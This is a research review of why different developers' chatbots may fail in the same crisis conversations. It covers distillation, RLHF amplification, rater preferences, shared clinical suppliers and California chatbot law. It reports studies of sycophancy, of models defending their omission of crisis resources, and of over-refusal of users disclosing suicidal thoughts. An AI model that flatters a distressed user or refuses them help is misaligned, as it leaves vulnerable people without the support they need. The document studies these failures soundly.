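The best-known evidence that competing models write alike comes from *Artificial Hivemind*, by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025). They compared more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests based on real users' messages, such as "Write a metaphor about time". Each model answered every request 50 times. Another program converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and these lists were used to score how similar pairs of answers were. Two answers with very similar meanings score close to 1.

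Among the 25 models the paper describes in detail, the average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Answers paired at random from the whole collection scored 0.1 to 0.2, but that is a weak comparison because most of those pairs were answers to different requests. The examples are more striking. The 1,250 metaphors about time formed two main clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around weaving. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several of the same phrases in descriptions of an iPhone case.

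People might also give similar answers, so a human comparison is useful. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked 26 models and about 250 people for legally reasonable quantities in 25 situations, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. On these questions, the models' answers were more uniform than the people's, even though the models learned from the public's writing.

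Still, similar wording is weaker evidence of a safety problem than shared failure is. Suppose two chatbots send the user in Dublin almost the same 200 words, but one gives an Irish helpline and the other an American one. Their similarity score would be close to 1, although only one failed. Two replies can also be worded quite differently and both ignore the remark about being a burden. Some similarity is desirable, because a good reply to a suicide plan should nearly always ask whether the person is safe right now.

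Similar writing has some value as a warning sign. In Tieman and Markou's study, models that wrote more alike shared somewhat more wrong answers. But that study used benchmark questions, and nobody seems to have tested whether the pairs of models that Jiang and colleagues found most alike also fail together in crisis conversations.

The cause of the similarity is also uncertain. Jiang and colleagues mention pretraining data, later training, memorisation and text written by other models as possible causes, but did not try to separate them. Later training can narrow a model's answers even if its pretraining text was diverse.

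### Learning from another developer's model

Distillation is a more direct route. A developer sends many prompts to an existing "teacher" model and trains a new "student" model to write similar replies. Developers often distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but the teacher can also be a competitor's model.

If the teacher model responds to a disclosure by asking about immediate danger and suggesting a suitable helpline, the student model can learn to do the same without its developer hiring clinicians. But the student also learns the teacher's omissions. If the teacher never invites the user to keep talking, the student trains on thousands of crisis replies without that invitation and with no sign that anything is missing. It could also pick up arbitrary details, such as giving American phone numbers to people in other countries.

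How much crisis behaviour a student model copies from its teacher depends on the prompts used to collect the teacher's outputs. A developer that collects a million solutions to maths problems may copy a lot of reasoning but hardly any crisis behaviour. A smaller collection of ordinary chats could pass on more of it if some of the users were in distress. The student imitates the teacher as it was when the outputs were collected, so it may keep a fault that the teacher's developer later fixes.

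Developers can also copy other models' outputs by accident, because people post chatbots' replies online and developers later collect those pages for pretraining. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* describes it as very likely that future models will learn from other developers' models this way. Web text could then gradually become a less independent source of training data, even for a company that never queries a competitor's model.

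American companies and officials have accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on a large scale. People still dispute how much distillation contributed to the Chinese models, and outsiders can't easily settle the question because developers keep their training data secret. Even an exact count of the copied replies would be of little use for understanding crisis conversations unless it showed how many of them involved distress.

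The similarity scores don't establish direct copying either, because chatbot text on the web and common human sources could also lead to them. Jiang and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.81 between DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which distillation might produce, but DeepSeek-V3 was just as close to a model from Alibaba, at 0.82. OpenAI's models also tended to resemble those of other developers generally.

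### Chinese developers' models in crisis tests

If Chinese models had copied their crisis behaviour from American ones, they should make some of the same specific mistakes. The published results are mostly average scores, which are a weak test of this. In DistressBench, the seven Chinese models scored between 69% and 78%, well within the American range. Neighbouring scores were statistically indistinguishable within one group of seven models, which included models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu.

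Evidence from other comparisons is mixed. In *Between Help and Harm*, DeepSeek's rate of harmful replies to self-harm messages was close to GPT-4o-mini's, and both had trouble with indirect requests. The other three models had the same trouble, so it is hardly a sign of copying. In the comparison by Santos and colleagues, DeepSeek did better overall than ChatGPT, although neither ever invited the user to keep talking.

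Transluce found that Chinese models reinforced delusions more often. Distillation from older American models could explain this, since those models had the same problem before their developers reduced it. Less safety training at the Chinese companies would explain it equally well. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to compare a Chinese model with the American version available when the Chinese model was being trained, not with the newest one.

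The public half of DistressBench will make a better test possible. It covers seven Chinese and 16 American models, which gives 112 Chinese-American pairs to compare. The most informative cases would be those where both models in a pair make an unusual mistake that other models of similar quality avoid, especially if their replies also share an arbitrary detail. A hint that nearly every model misses would provide little evidence about which model learned from which.

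### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have varied the pretraining text and then tested how the models respond to people in crisis. Varying the text is feasible, and it can clearly affect what a model does well. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) compared models of the same size trained on equal amounts of text from different web collections. Among models with 3.36 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and 60 billion tokens of training text, the FineWeb-Edu model scored 73.65% on a set of easy science questions, while the C4 model scored 60.77%.

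A crisis version could start with one ordinary web collection. Researchers would train some models on all of it and others on a copy in which unrelated pages replace everything about emotional distress. They would then give half of each group one kind of later training and half another, with several random starting points for every combination. All the models would answer the same crisis conversations, and clinicians would rate the difficulty of each conversation beforehand. The pattern of excess co-failure would help separate the two causes:

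| What two models share | If pretraining text is the main cause | If later training is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Both | High | High |
| Pretraining text only | High | Low |
| Later training only | Low | High |
| Neither | Low | Low |

Using a completely different collection for the second group would change the topics, period and style of the text all at once. If that group then failed in different conversations, the cause might not be how the text covers distress. *Common Corpus* (2025) describes one candidate, made of openly licensed and public-domain text, which contained less than 2% of the pages from the top 1,000 domains of FineWeb, a large web collection.

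Researchers should also test the base models before any later training. These models continue text and don't reliably answer a user, so researchers would have to present each conversation as a transcript to complete, with a few neutral examples to show the format. Small models might fail almost every conversation, and their failures would then overlap regardless of what text they were trained on. An alternative that needs less compute is to continue pretraining a capable open model such as OLMo on two versions of the same extra text, one with good responses to indirect distress and one without. This could show whether such responses help, but it would provide less evidence about models that never see them.

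## Preference tuning and the replies that models favour

After pretraining, a model could answer a disclosure of suicidal thoughts in many ways, from a counsellor's question to a stranger's bad advice. Preference tuning makes some of these replies much more likely than others. If different developers' raters prefer similar replies, their models could develop the same tendencies.

### From comparisons to replies

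Suppose a user writes that their family would be better off without them and that they just want someone to understand. Reply A comforts the user and agrees that they know their family best. Reply B gently questions the belief and asks whether the user is thinking about suicide. A rater reading quickly may find B abrupt and choose A, although most counsellors would want B.

The developer collects many such comparisons and uses them to train a reward model, which gives each reply a score, r. The standard formula for turning scores into choices, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is:

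P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If 60% of raters choose A, its score has to be about 0.41 higher than B's.

The developer then tunes the chatbot to write replies with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out this procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If tuning finds the best balance between score and penalty, the odds of A against B become:

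new odds = old odds × e^((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. If the starting model writes A and B equally often and β is 0.1, the tuned model writes A about 98% of the time, although only 60% of raters preferred it. Tuning doesn't reach this ideal in practice, and real models choose among far more than two replies, but a mild preference among raters can still become a strong tendency in the model. A developer can also generate several replies and send the one with the highest score, which has a similar effect without changing the model. With four replies, users would receive A 94% of the time.

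Suppose a competitor hires its own raters, and 55% of them choose A. With the same β, the competitor's model will write A 88% of the time. The two models would both write A in 25% of such conversations before tuning and in 87% afterwards.

Average scores might not reveal this change. If the raters lean towards B by the same margins in an equal number of other conversations, each model still fails half the time overall, as it did before tuning. But the co-failure rate rises from 25% to 43%, because both models now fail in the conversations where their raters preferred the wrong reply. This happens only if the two groups of raters lean the same way in the same conversations.

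### Do raters prefer agreement?

In an early analysis, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied raters' choices between pairs of replies in HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset. They described each pair with 23 features and estimated how well each feature predicted the choice. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors that raters would prefer a reply. Raters also favoured truthful replies, so they did not simply reward flattery.

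More recently, researchers at Meta found a weaker pattern (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026, *From Preference Data to Personalization*). They noted that agreeing with a user is often right, so they also recorded whether the user's claim was valid. They compared HH-RLHF with votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, and with Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries.

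| Dataset | Preferred reply agreed more | Equal | Preferred reply agreed less | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

Raters often favoured agreement most when the user was right. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, raters favoured agreement by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but leaned slightly against it in Community Alignment. Community Alignment raters also leaned against agreement, by 7.7 points, when users made unsupported claims about themselves. This category is probably the closest to a user's belief that they are a burden, but the other two datasets had too few examples of it to compare.

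Two developers that collect preferences differently could therefore push their models in opposite directions. Even small gaps could do harm, because tuning can amplify them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train any models on these comparisons, so they could not measure how much the gaps matter.

They did train models for a related experiment on judge models, which developers often use in place of human raters. They asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate" the user's views and penalised those that challenged them. Two companies could easily make this mistake separately, since both would want a supportive chatbot.

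Bhattacharjee and colleagues then tuned a small Llama model with instructions that emphasised one of 20 such values or its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the models wrongly agreed with users in 39.9% of cases when the instructions emphasised the value, 37.9% when they were neutral and 36.9% when they emphasised the opposite. The gap had grown steadily during training but was still modest, even though the researchers had picked values likely to cause the problem. Twenty randomly chosen values had mixed effects.

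### Sycophancy across developers

Models from many developers are sycophantic, but to very different degrees. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 test in which users stated a wrong opinion. Models from seven families agreed with them 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%.

The Meta researchers found an even wider range when they tested 14 models from five developers on 3,298 messages containing doubtful claims. The best model endorsed or failed to challenge a claim it should have questioned in 0.18% of cases, and the worst did so in 47.88%. The best model fails so rarely that the two can hardly ever fail on the same message.

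The models were more sycophantic with users who seemed closed to disagreement, averaging 34.2% compared with 14.0% for the most open users. This could matter in a crisis, when a person may be certain that nothing will help. Putting a short profile of the user before the message also made all 14 models more sycophantic, with increases from 0.3 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A chatbot's memory of a user could therefore worsen a weakness that several developers' models share.

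The broadest comparison covers ordinary decisions, such as how to invest or how much to give away. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. The imbalance had not changed significantly since 2024, so developers do not seem to be competing to make their models more agreeable.

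In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment with 1,500 people, participants rated a deliberately more sycophantic chatbot as slightly less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary version. The ordinary version also brought people with opposite leanings closer together, apparently because it gave them useful information along with the flattery. It is unclear whether these results would hold for people in distress, who may want agreement more and be less able to discount it.

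### What models choose when they see a better reply

The DistressBench experiment in which models compared their own replies with clinicians' replies also shows what kind of reply models favour. Rein and colleagues ran it on 120 conversations with the 22 of the 25 models that were still available. For each model, they selected criteria that all three judges agreed its reply had failed and the clinician's reply had met. This gave 3,922 failed criteria.

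Each model chose which of the two unlabelled replies was better and, in a separate question, which one met the criterion. The results below cover 21 models and 3,687 criteria. Rein and colleagues excluded Llama 4 Maverick because it often could not tell a deliberately weak reply from the clinician's. They also set aside inconsistent answers.

| What the model did | Share of the lost weight |
|---|---|
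| Preferred the clinician's reply and named the missing step | 7.1% |
| Preferred the clinician's reply without naming the step | 3.9% |
| Could identify the reply that met the criterion but did not prefer it | 85.0% |
| Could not identify the reply that met the criterion | 4.1% |

The "lost weight" is the total importance of the failed criteria, as rated by clinicians. The 85.0% figure varied little by type of criterion, from 77.3% for compassion to 88.6% for de-escalation.

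When models explained their choices, they argued that the omission was right in 39.4% of cases where they had left out crisis resources and 33.6% where they had left out de-escalation, but only 5.3% where they had left out compassion. The models could usually spot these elements when told what to look for, so they seem to have learned a different standard for a good reply, although they may also be less able to write a good reply than to recognise one.

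Part of the models' preference for their own replies comes from length. Models chose the clinician's reply 5.3% of the time when it was shortest relative to their own and 15.8% when it was longest. But length can't explain most of the preference, because models still preferred their own reply in 92.8% of the 607 conversations where the two were similar in length.

The clinicians' style seems to matter more. When Rein and colleagues replaced the clinician's reply with another model's reply that met the same criterion, models chose the replacement 34.0% of the time, compared with 10.4% for the clinician's reply. The 85.0% is therefore an upper estimate of how much of the lost weight reflects a dislike of the missing step itself.

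Models also chose replies from other developers' models (33.9%) more often than replies from their own developer's other models (27.7%), so a preference for their own family's writing doesn't fully explain their choices. Models from competing companies may share preferences that clinicians don't. Similar preference tuning would produce this pattern, and similar pretraining text could too.

The test can't show which stage of training was responsible, because it included only finished models. Researchers would need to repeat it with copies of the same model saved before and after preference tuning. The models' standard may be reasonable in some cases, since the clinicians hardly agreed about which replies they would send.

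### Before and after tuning

An older study compares models before and after tuning, although on a much less serious task. In *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024) asked models to review 742 books and compared the results with Goodreads readers' reviews. For each book, they calculated how positive the reviews were on average, from 0 to 1.

| Source of the reviews | Books with an average above 0.95 |
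|---|---|
| Goodreads readers | 2.8% |
| Llama 2, pretrained only | 5.9% |
| Vicuna, Llama 2 trained on example replies | 44.7% |
| Llama 2 Chat, Meta's preference-tuned version | 82.1% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 100% |

The pretrained model was nearly as critical as the readers, so the extreme positivity came from later training. Meta also trained Llama 2 Chat on example replies, so preference tuning may not account for the whole increase. OpenAI's models had the same bias as Meta's.

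A narrower range of replies can be an improvement. Wu and colleagues also found that models' solutions to programming problems were more alike than people's but more often correct.

The origin of sycophancy is less clear. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) used multiple-choice questions to compare 13 checkpoints, or copies of models saved at different stages, from five open model lineages. It found two kinds of sycophancy with different origins. Every base model already deferred to a claim in the prompt, and deferred more to a professor than to an unreliable person. But base models largely kept their answer when the user objected to it afterwards, while every model with later training gave in more often.

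If crisis conversations follow the same pattern, a chatbot's tendency to accept a user's opening statement that they are worthless may come from pretraining, while a tendency to suggest a helpline and drop the idea as soon as the user objects may come from later training.

### When models learn to refuse

Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a disclosure of suicidal thoughts contains many of the same words. A model that doesn't distinguish between the two may turn away someone who is asking for support.

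*Risk and Refusal* tested this with eight models and three collections of social media posts about suicide or self-harm. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini refused or avoided engaging with 20.9% to 28.4% of the posts, depending on the collection. The rate was 9.5% to 18.9% for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.3% to 7.0% for GPT-4o mini. The other five models rarely refused.

The researchers then searched six open models for a "refusal direction", a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. They found it using ordinary requests that didn't mention suicide or self-harm. In Phi and Llama, the pattern also predicted which disclosures the model would refuse. In a random pair of one refused and one answered disclosure, the refused one had the stronger pattern 73% to 93% of the time, depending on the model and collection. When the researchers removed the pattern, explicit refusals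 fell to 0.7% or less in both models.

This is fairly strong evidence that two developers' models turn people away through a similar mechanism. But the pattern separated harmful from harmless requests in all six open models, and most of those models rarely refused a disclosure. So models can share a mechanism without failing in the same way. The experiment also doesn't show at which stage of training the models learned to apply this mechanism to people in distress.

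Removing the pattern did not make the replies safer. In five of six comparisons, more replies had at least one problem on a 29-item checklist after the removal, such as ignoring the user's distress or giving inaccurate information. For Llama's replies to Reddit posts, the share with a problem rose from 48.2% to 71.9%. A developer that only tried to reduce refusals could end up with warmer replies that still miss the danger.

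Telling the models that a post was about suicide did not reliably help either, and on the Reddit posts it made replies riskier in four of the eight models. Instructions written with clinicians worked much better. They significantly reduced risk in 22 of 24 comparisons and reduced refusals in the models that refused most. As in the DistressBench preference test, the models seem capable of better replies than they give by default. A single judge model, GPT-5 nano, graded all of these replies, so it could have missed some remaining problems.

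### Models from the same base can fail on different questions

DistressBench scores for Meta's models range from 41.2% to 88.4%, which suggests that the general recipe for preference tuning doesn't determine how models fail and that the details matter a great deal. But these models also differ in size, age and pretraining, so the gap can't be attributed to tuning alone.

Huang and Cai (2026) make a cleaner comparison in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*. They followed 30 open model lineages through 741 checkpoints, including several models that different teams had tuned from the same base. Each test began with a short moral story and a verdict the researchers had written as if it were the model's. The user then stated an opinion or challenged the verdict, and the model gave a second verdict.

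In most lineages, models already gave in to users before any later training, and that training could raise or lower the overall rate. This partly conflicts with what Yao and colleagues found about base models, possibly because they let models choose their own first answer. A model may abandon a verdict more readily if it didn't choose it.

A model's own later training mostly determined which questions it gave in on. Huang and Cai tried to predict these questions for six finished models, after accounting for how often the models changed their verdict without pressure. When the user stated an opposing opinion, predicting from the model's own checkpoint after preference tuning removed 85% to 98% of the remaining error. The best checkpoint from a differently tuned model with the same base removed at most 44%, and the base itself at most 15%.

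This is the strongest evidence against the idea that a common training recipe makes models fail in the same conversations. It suggests that models can inherit a shared failure mode from pretraining and then develop different weaknesses during tuning. Competitors' models usually also have different base models, so their failures might overlap even less.

But this evidence has important limits for crisis conversations. The tests asked open models, smaller than the leading chatbots, for one-word verdicts, mostly on moral stories. The prediction also adjusts for how models answer without pressure, so the raw overlap between models could be larger. Different tuning data may have produced the different weak spots, so two developers could still give their models the same weak spots if their raters prefer the same replies to the same kinds of disclosure. Those preferences depend partly on the instructions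 the raters follow.

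## Rater guidelines, clinical advice and legal rules that developers share

Clinicians at two competing developers, trained on similar textbooks, may both write a rule that the chatbot should ask whether a user is thinking about suicide when the user says their family would be better off without them. Both teams may also forget to include that rule. In either case, the two companies' models could behave alike.

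### From a written rule to a reply

The rule can reach the model in several ways. Human raters read it and choose replies that ask the question, and preference tuning rewards such replies. A judge model can apply the rule to far more replies than people could read. The developer can also put it in the system prompt. If nobody thought of the rule, it will be missing from all three.

Some developers also publish general rules for their models. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how the company uses its rules, the Model Spec. The Model Spec combines hard rules with defaults that users can change, such as tone, and gives examples of good and bad replies to difficult requests. OpenAI trains and evaluates its models against it but writes it mainly for people to read. It usually describes behaviour that the company hopes its models will reach within about three months.

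OpenAI gives several reasons why models don't always follow these rules. Training can lag behind a new rule or accidentally teach the opposite, and it can't cover every situation. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in new situations. The last two problems may matter most in crisis conversations, which are rare and varied.

Written guidelines can still change behaviour considerably. *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT mental health guardrails*, in Becker's Behavioral Health, reported that ChatGPT's replies broke OpenAI's mental health guidelines about 65% to 80% less often after an October 2025 update. This measure doesn't capture problems that the guidelines left out.

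Models from the same company can behave quite differently. Anthropic had three Claude models continue older conversations, some of which had become sycophantic, and checked whether they corrected course. Haiku 4.5 corrected course appropriately 37% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Opus 4.5 10%. Anthropic attributes Haiku's result to training that emphasised pushing back, which users can find excessive.

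A model's responses can also depend on the product it is used in. A reporter for CrisisTalk found that ChatGPT's voice mode offered no mental health resources in a case where the text version did, although OpenAI said both used GPT-4o. So two companies with similar guidelines could still have models that fail in different conversations.

### What the companies have published

Raters' detailed instructions are mostly private, so the comparison below uses the companies' public documents and a summary of their policies that Saltz and Leibowicz compiled in February 2026 for their Partnership on AI primer. It uses no leaked documents. The main sources are Anthropic's suicide and self-harm protocol, the post on Gemini by Bell and Richardson, and several posts from OpenAI and Meta.

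| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising risk | Trains ChatGPT to notice risk that builds up over time | Uses detectors that also flag fiction about suicide and users worried about someone else | Trains Gemini to recognise acute mental health situations | Flags worrying chats by teenagers whose parents use its supervision tools |
| Naming a crisis line | Trains ChatGPT to name 988 in the US, Samaritans in the UK and the directory Find A Helpline elsewhere | Shows local helplines in a banner and trains Claude to refer users to trained people | Shows a panel for calling, texting or chatting with a hotline | Leaves banners and blocks to the outside developers who use its Llama models |
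| Continuing the conversation | Combines support, such as grounding exercises, with referrals | Designs Claude to remain supportive | Keeps the hotline option visible for the rest of the chat | Uses clinicians' feedback to avoid ending chats too abruptly |
| Contacting others | Can notify a contact the user named in advance | Trains Claude to encourage contact with trusted people | Directs users to human support | Can alert a supervising parent |

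The companies agree most about crisis lines. They differ more in what else the chatbot should do and whether the company should contact anyone.

Developers' rules on asking users directly about suicide are less clear. Suicide prevention courses commonly teach people to ask, but neither Anthropic's protocol nor Google's post mentions doing so, though one of Anthropic's tests checks whether Claude asks clarifying questions. In an example that Saltz and Leibowicz collected, ChatGPT asked whether the user was safe, but one reply isn't enough to tell whether a rule required the question.

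Developers' rules on fiction and role-play are also hard to compare. Anthropic's banner can appear when a story centres on suicide, but the protocol doesn't cover what Claude should write in the story itself. Google has protections to stop Gemini from acting as a companion to minors, which would limit some kinds of role-play. xAI, which makes Grok, allows explicit content in some modes but prohibits promoting harm to the user's own life. None of these rules covers what a chatbot should do when a story seems to be about the user. Transluce found that recent models will still help in that situation.

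OpenAI has had a general rule against encouraging self-harm since at least February 2025, when the blogger thezvi listed it in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* along with a rule about supporting users in mental health discussions. Of the six companies in Saltz and Leibowicz's summary, only DeepSeek had no public policy on suicide or self-harm.

Partnership on AI later sorted the companies' responses to suicide and self-harm into six common types. Current methods range from crisis-line referrals to grounding, in which a person focuses on their surroundings to calm down. Saltz and Leibowicz found that most companies agreed on offering crisis resources but disagreed on how much more to do. Their sample replies range from a long, supportive message with several helplines to a one-sentence refusal with a link.

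A developer's published policy doesn't always predict how its model will reply. Saltz and Leibowicz report that Google's policy was to redirect users to crisis resources without continuing the conversation when a message seemed very likely to involve suicide or self-harm. But when they asked Gemini about self-harm that same month, it listed coping techniques. Google's filter may not have rated the message as risky enough to trigger the redirect. A researcher who relied on the policy alone would have expected Gemini and ChatGPT to behave differently, but their replies were very similar.

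### Suppliers and advisers in common

Similar policies are weak evidence of a common source, because two companies can easily reach an obvious rule separately. The evidence for a shared supplier is stronger when both companies name it.

ThroughLine, a startup that maintains a directory of helplines, is the clearest case of a partner that developers share. Anthropic's protocol and OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT* both name it as a partner. Reuters reported that Google is also a partner, though Bell and Richardson don't mention ThroughLine in their post. CrisisTalk reported that Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, named it as a partner too.

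ThroughLine supplies advice as well as phone numbers. Its experts helped draft OpenAI's and Anthropic's help pages on crisis lines. Both pages reassure users who feel nervous about calling and suggest a way to start, such as telling the helpline that they have never done this before. Anthropic also worked with ThroughLine on how to respond to a crisis with empathy and built that advice into its product. If the advice suited some users badly, several companies could fail those users in the same way.

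ThroughLine's directory also affects what some models write. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to recommend Find A Helpline, which ThroughLine maintains, to users outside the US and UK. An error in the directory could therefore reach a user through the model's reply as well as the banner.

But companies that share a supplier can have different policies. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all hired ThroughLine, yet in the study that HealthDay described, Gemini was much more reluctant to answer than ChatGPT or Claude. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, it even declined to give national suicide statistics. Some of the ThroughLine contracts may be newer than the tests.

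Other suppliers have a narrower role or are harder to trace. Anthropic sends users to a safety plan tool from the nonprofit Koko, which Character.AI also named as a partner. A safety plan is a short personal list of warning signs, ways to cope and people to contact. If the tool worked badly for some users, the problem would affect both products even if neither model made a mistake.

Axios did not name the AI companies that pay Mpathic, the consultancy behind the mPACT benchmark. If Mpathic's clinicians overlooked a warning sign, the models they had helped improve could miss it too, and the benchmark would not reveal the failure.

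Developers may also use the same contractors to recruit raters, which could cause their models to fail in similar ways. No first-hand public document appears to confirm that one contractor's raters have judged crisis replies for two of these developers.

The companies consult some of the same outside experts, at least in meetings. In March 2026, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI discussed suicide and self-harm with the American Psychological Association, Mental Health America and other groups at a workshop run by Partnership on AI. The American Psychological Association's chief executive also contributed a statement to OpenAI's announcement of its rules for teenagers. Anthropic works separately with the International Association for Suicide Prevention, which gathers advice from clinicians, researchers and people who have had suicidal thoughts.

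The companies that attended the workshop may not have adopted the same advice. But Partnership on AI plans to recommend three to five practices that the participants agree on and to publish detailed guidance on using them, which would create a common source that researchers could examine.

Developers may also come to share safety standards that the Youth AI Safety Institute is developing for AI products. The institute's *A new partnership with Crisis Text Line to develop AI safety standards* announced that Crisis Text Line, a text-based helpline that has handled more than 12 million crisis conversations in the US, will help. That experience should be more relevant to chatbots than advice based on face-to-face therapy. However, people who text a crisis line have chosen to contact one, so they may differ from chatbot users who never would.

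### Clinical advice written for human helpers

Much of the crisis advice available to AI developers describes how one person should help another. Partnership on AI lists adapting this advice to chatbots as a challenge for the whole field.

Referrals are one example. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research in which a warm handoff, where a provider connects the person directly to further care, worked significantly better than an electronic referral for adolescents with depression and anxiety. A chatbot following the same written rule, "connect the person with professional help", usually just displays a phone number. The rule may be identical in both cases, but the chatbot leaves out the direct connection that made the handoff effective. Every company that applies the rule this way will have the same weakness.

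Advice on self-harm has a similar problem. Dialectical behaviour therapy, a well-tested treatment, teaches people to manage strong urges with cold temperatures, intense exercise and slow breathing. In Saltz and Leibowicz's examples, ChatGPT and Gemini both suggested cold and exercise, but also a substitute that involves mild pain. Some clinicians advise against such substitutes because the person is still using pain to cope.

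A therapist can choose a technique for a particular patient and change it if it doesn't help, but the chatbots suggested techniques to someone they knew almost nothing about. The similarity between their suggestions doesn't show where they came from. Both companies' clinicians may have recommended them, or both models may have learned them from public web pages about self-harm.

### How the law could produce one template

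Unlike clinical advice, California law makes some crisis measures compulsory. *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (California Legislature, 2025) bars companies from offering a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a notice that refers users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts. The definition of a companion chatbot depends on whether it can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. *AB 1988* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026), an analysis of a later bill, argues that general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini can qualify.

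SB 243 leaves much of the protocol to the company. For example, it requires evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation, but Daily Journal noted that it gives no guidance on them. Companies must also publish their protocols, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* explains. A company that is unsure what would satisfy a court can therefore copy whichever competitor's protocol looks safest. Anthropic's protocol covers detection, referrals and evidence-based methods, much as the law requires, but it doesn't mention SB 243, so the resemblance alone doesn't show that the law shaped it.

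The risk of lawsuits adds to the pressure. Someone harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 for each one. In *AI Companion Tech Governance*, Engle, Atleson and Evans (2026) counted more than 25 private cases over mental health-related harms from chatbots, many with similar legal arguments. One of the three goals in OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) includes protecting the company from legal and reputational harm.

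A company can much more easily show a court that its chatbot displayed a helpline than that a reply made someone calmer. Legal pressure could therefore encourage every developer to improve referrals first and give less attention to de-escalation, where models in DistressBench did worse. But SB 243 can't have caused the original imbalance, because California passed it only in 2025 and the older models that Santos and colleagues tested already tended to encourage users to seek help without inviting them to keep talking.

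AB 1988, a bill introduced in California in 2026, would prescribe much more of the response. It would apply when a user's statement reasonably indicates that they intend or want to harm themselves or someone else. After the first such statement, the chatbot would have to acknowledge the distress without judgement, encourage the user to seek human support and display contact details for 988. It would also have to tell the user that many people feel relief after a short conversation with a crisis counsellor.

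After a second statement within 72 hours, the chatbot would have to stop replying until a human moderator had reviewed the conversation. The bill describes this pause as a way to interrupt rumination and encourage contact with people. The pause could help a user whose chatbot has been reinforcing their despair, because the chatbot would have to stop if the detector caught the danger, even if the model had missed it. But it could also remove the only support acceptable to someone who was using the chatbot to get through the night and would not call a helpline.

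The bill would require every covered chatbot to pause the conversation in this situation, even though some companies might otherwise continue it, so a mistake in the rule would affect all of these chatbots. Companies would still use their own detectors, so a message might count as serious enough to trigger the pause on one chatbot but not on another.

At least nine states had laws on chatbots and mental health by May 2026, according to Engle and colleagues. Newer laws in Washington, Oregon and Idaho add duties such as basing protocols on clinical best practice. A company that offers one chatbot nationwide may find it simplest to follow the strictest rules everywhere, but that would work only if the rules are compatible. Partnership on AI warns that requirements in different places may contradict each other or lack supporting evidence. The laws could then push companies towards one template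 in some respects and regional versions in others.

### When the same rule helps and when it fails

Some uniformity is useful. If every chatbot offers human help to a suicidal user, the replies will be similar because the companies agree on what the user needs. A common rule can also help a company adopt a good practice without having to learn it from its own mistakes.

However, a common rule can fail the same people everywhere. Suppose three companies have their own rules for referring users to help, and each rule fails 15% of users. If the failures are independent, all three chatbots will fail about 3 users in 1,000. The companies then agree on a better rule that fails only 10%. Each company's failure rate drops by a third, but if the rule fails the same people on every chatbot, all three will fail the same 100 users in 1,000.

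The new rule leaves someone who uses only one chatbot better off on average, but someone who would have tried all three much worse off. Companies could keep most of the benefit by agreeing on the aim, such as connecting the user with another person, while offering several ways to reach it.

Saltz and Leibowicz describe how fear of the police or involuntary hospital treatment can keep people with suicidal thoughts from seeking help. If every chatbot responds to a disclosure of such thoughts by urging the user to call emergency services, people with this fear may stop talking to all of them. A rule that chatbots also suggest a trusted friend or an anonymous text line would suit more people and still offer them human help.

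Shared referral rules also depend on the same helplines having enough staff. OpenAI and Anthropic both warn users that they may have to wait when demand is high. If new laws cause many chatbots to refer more people at once, the extra calls will go to many of the same services. Google's charitable arm has promised $30 million over three years to help helplines around the world expand. As part of this, a partner will use Gemini in software that trains helpline staff and volunteers. This could help more people get an answer, but some of the people answering may have practised with one of the same models that refer users to them.

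Researchers could use the differences between companies' policies to test whether shared rules cause models to fail together. If so, models should fail together more often where their developers' rules share a weakness than where the rules differ, after accounting for how hard each conversation is. Public documents would allow only a rough test, because private rater guidelines may match where the published summaries differ.

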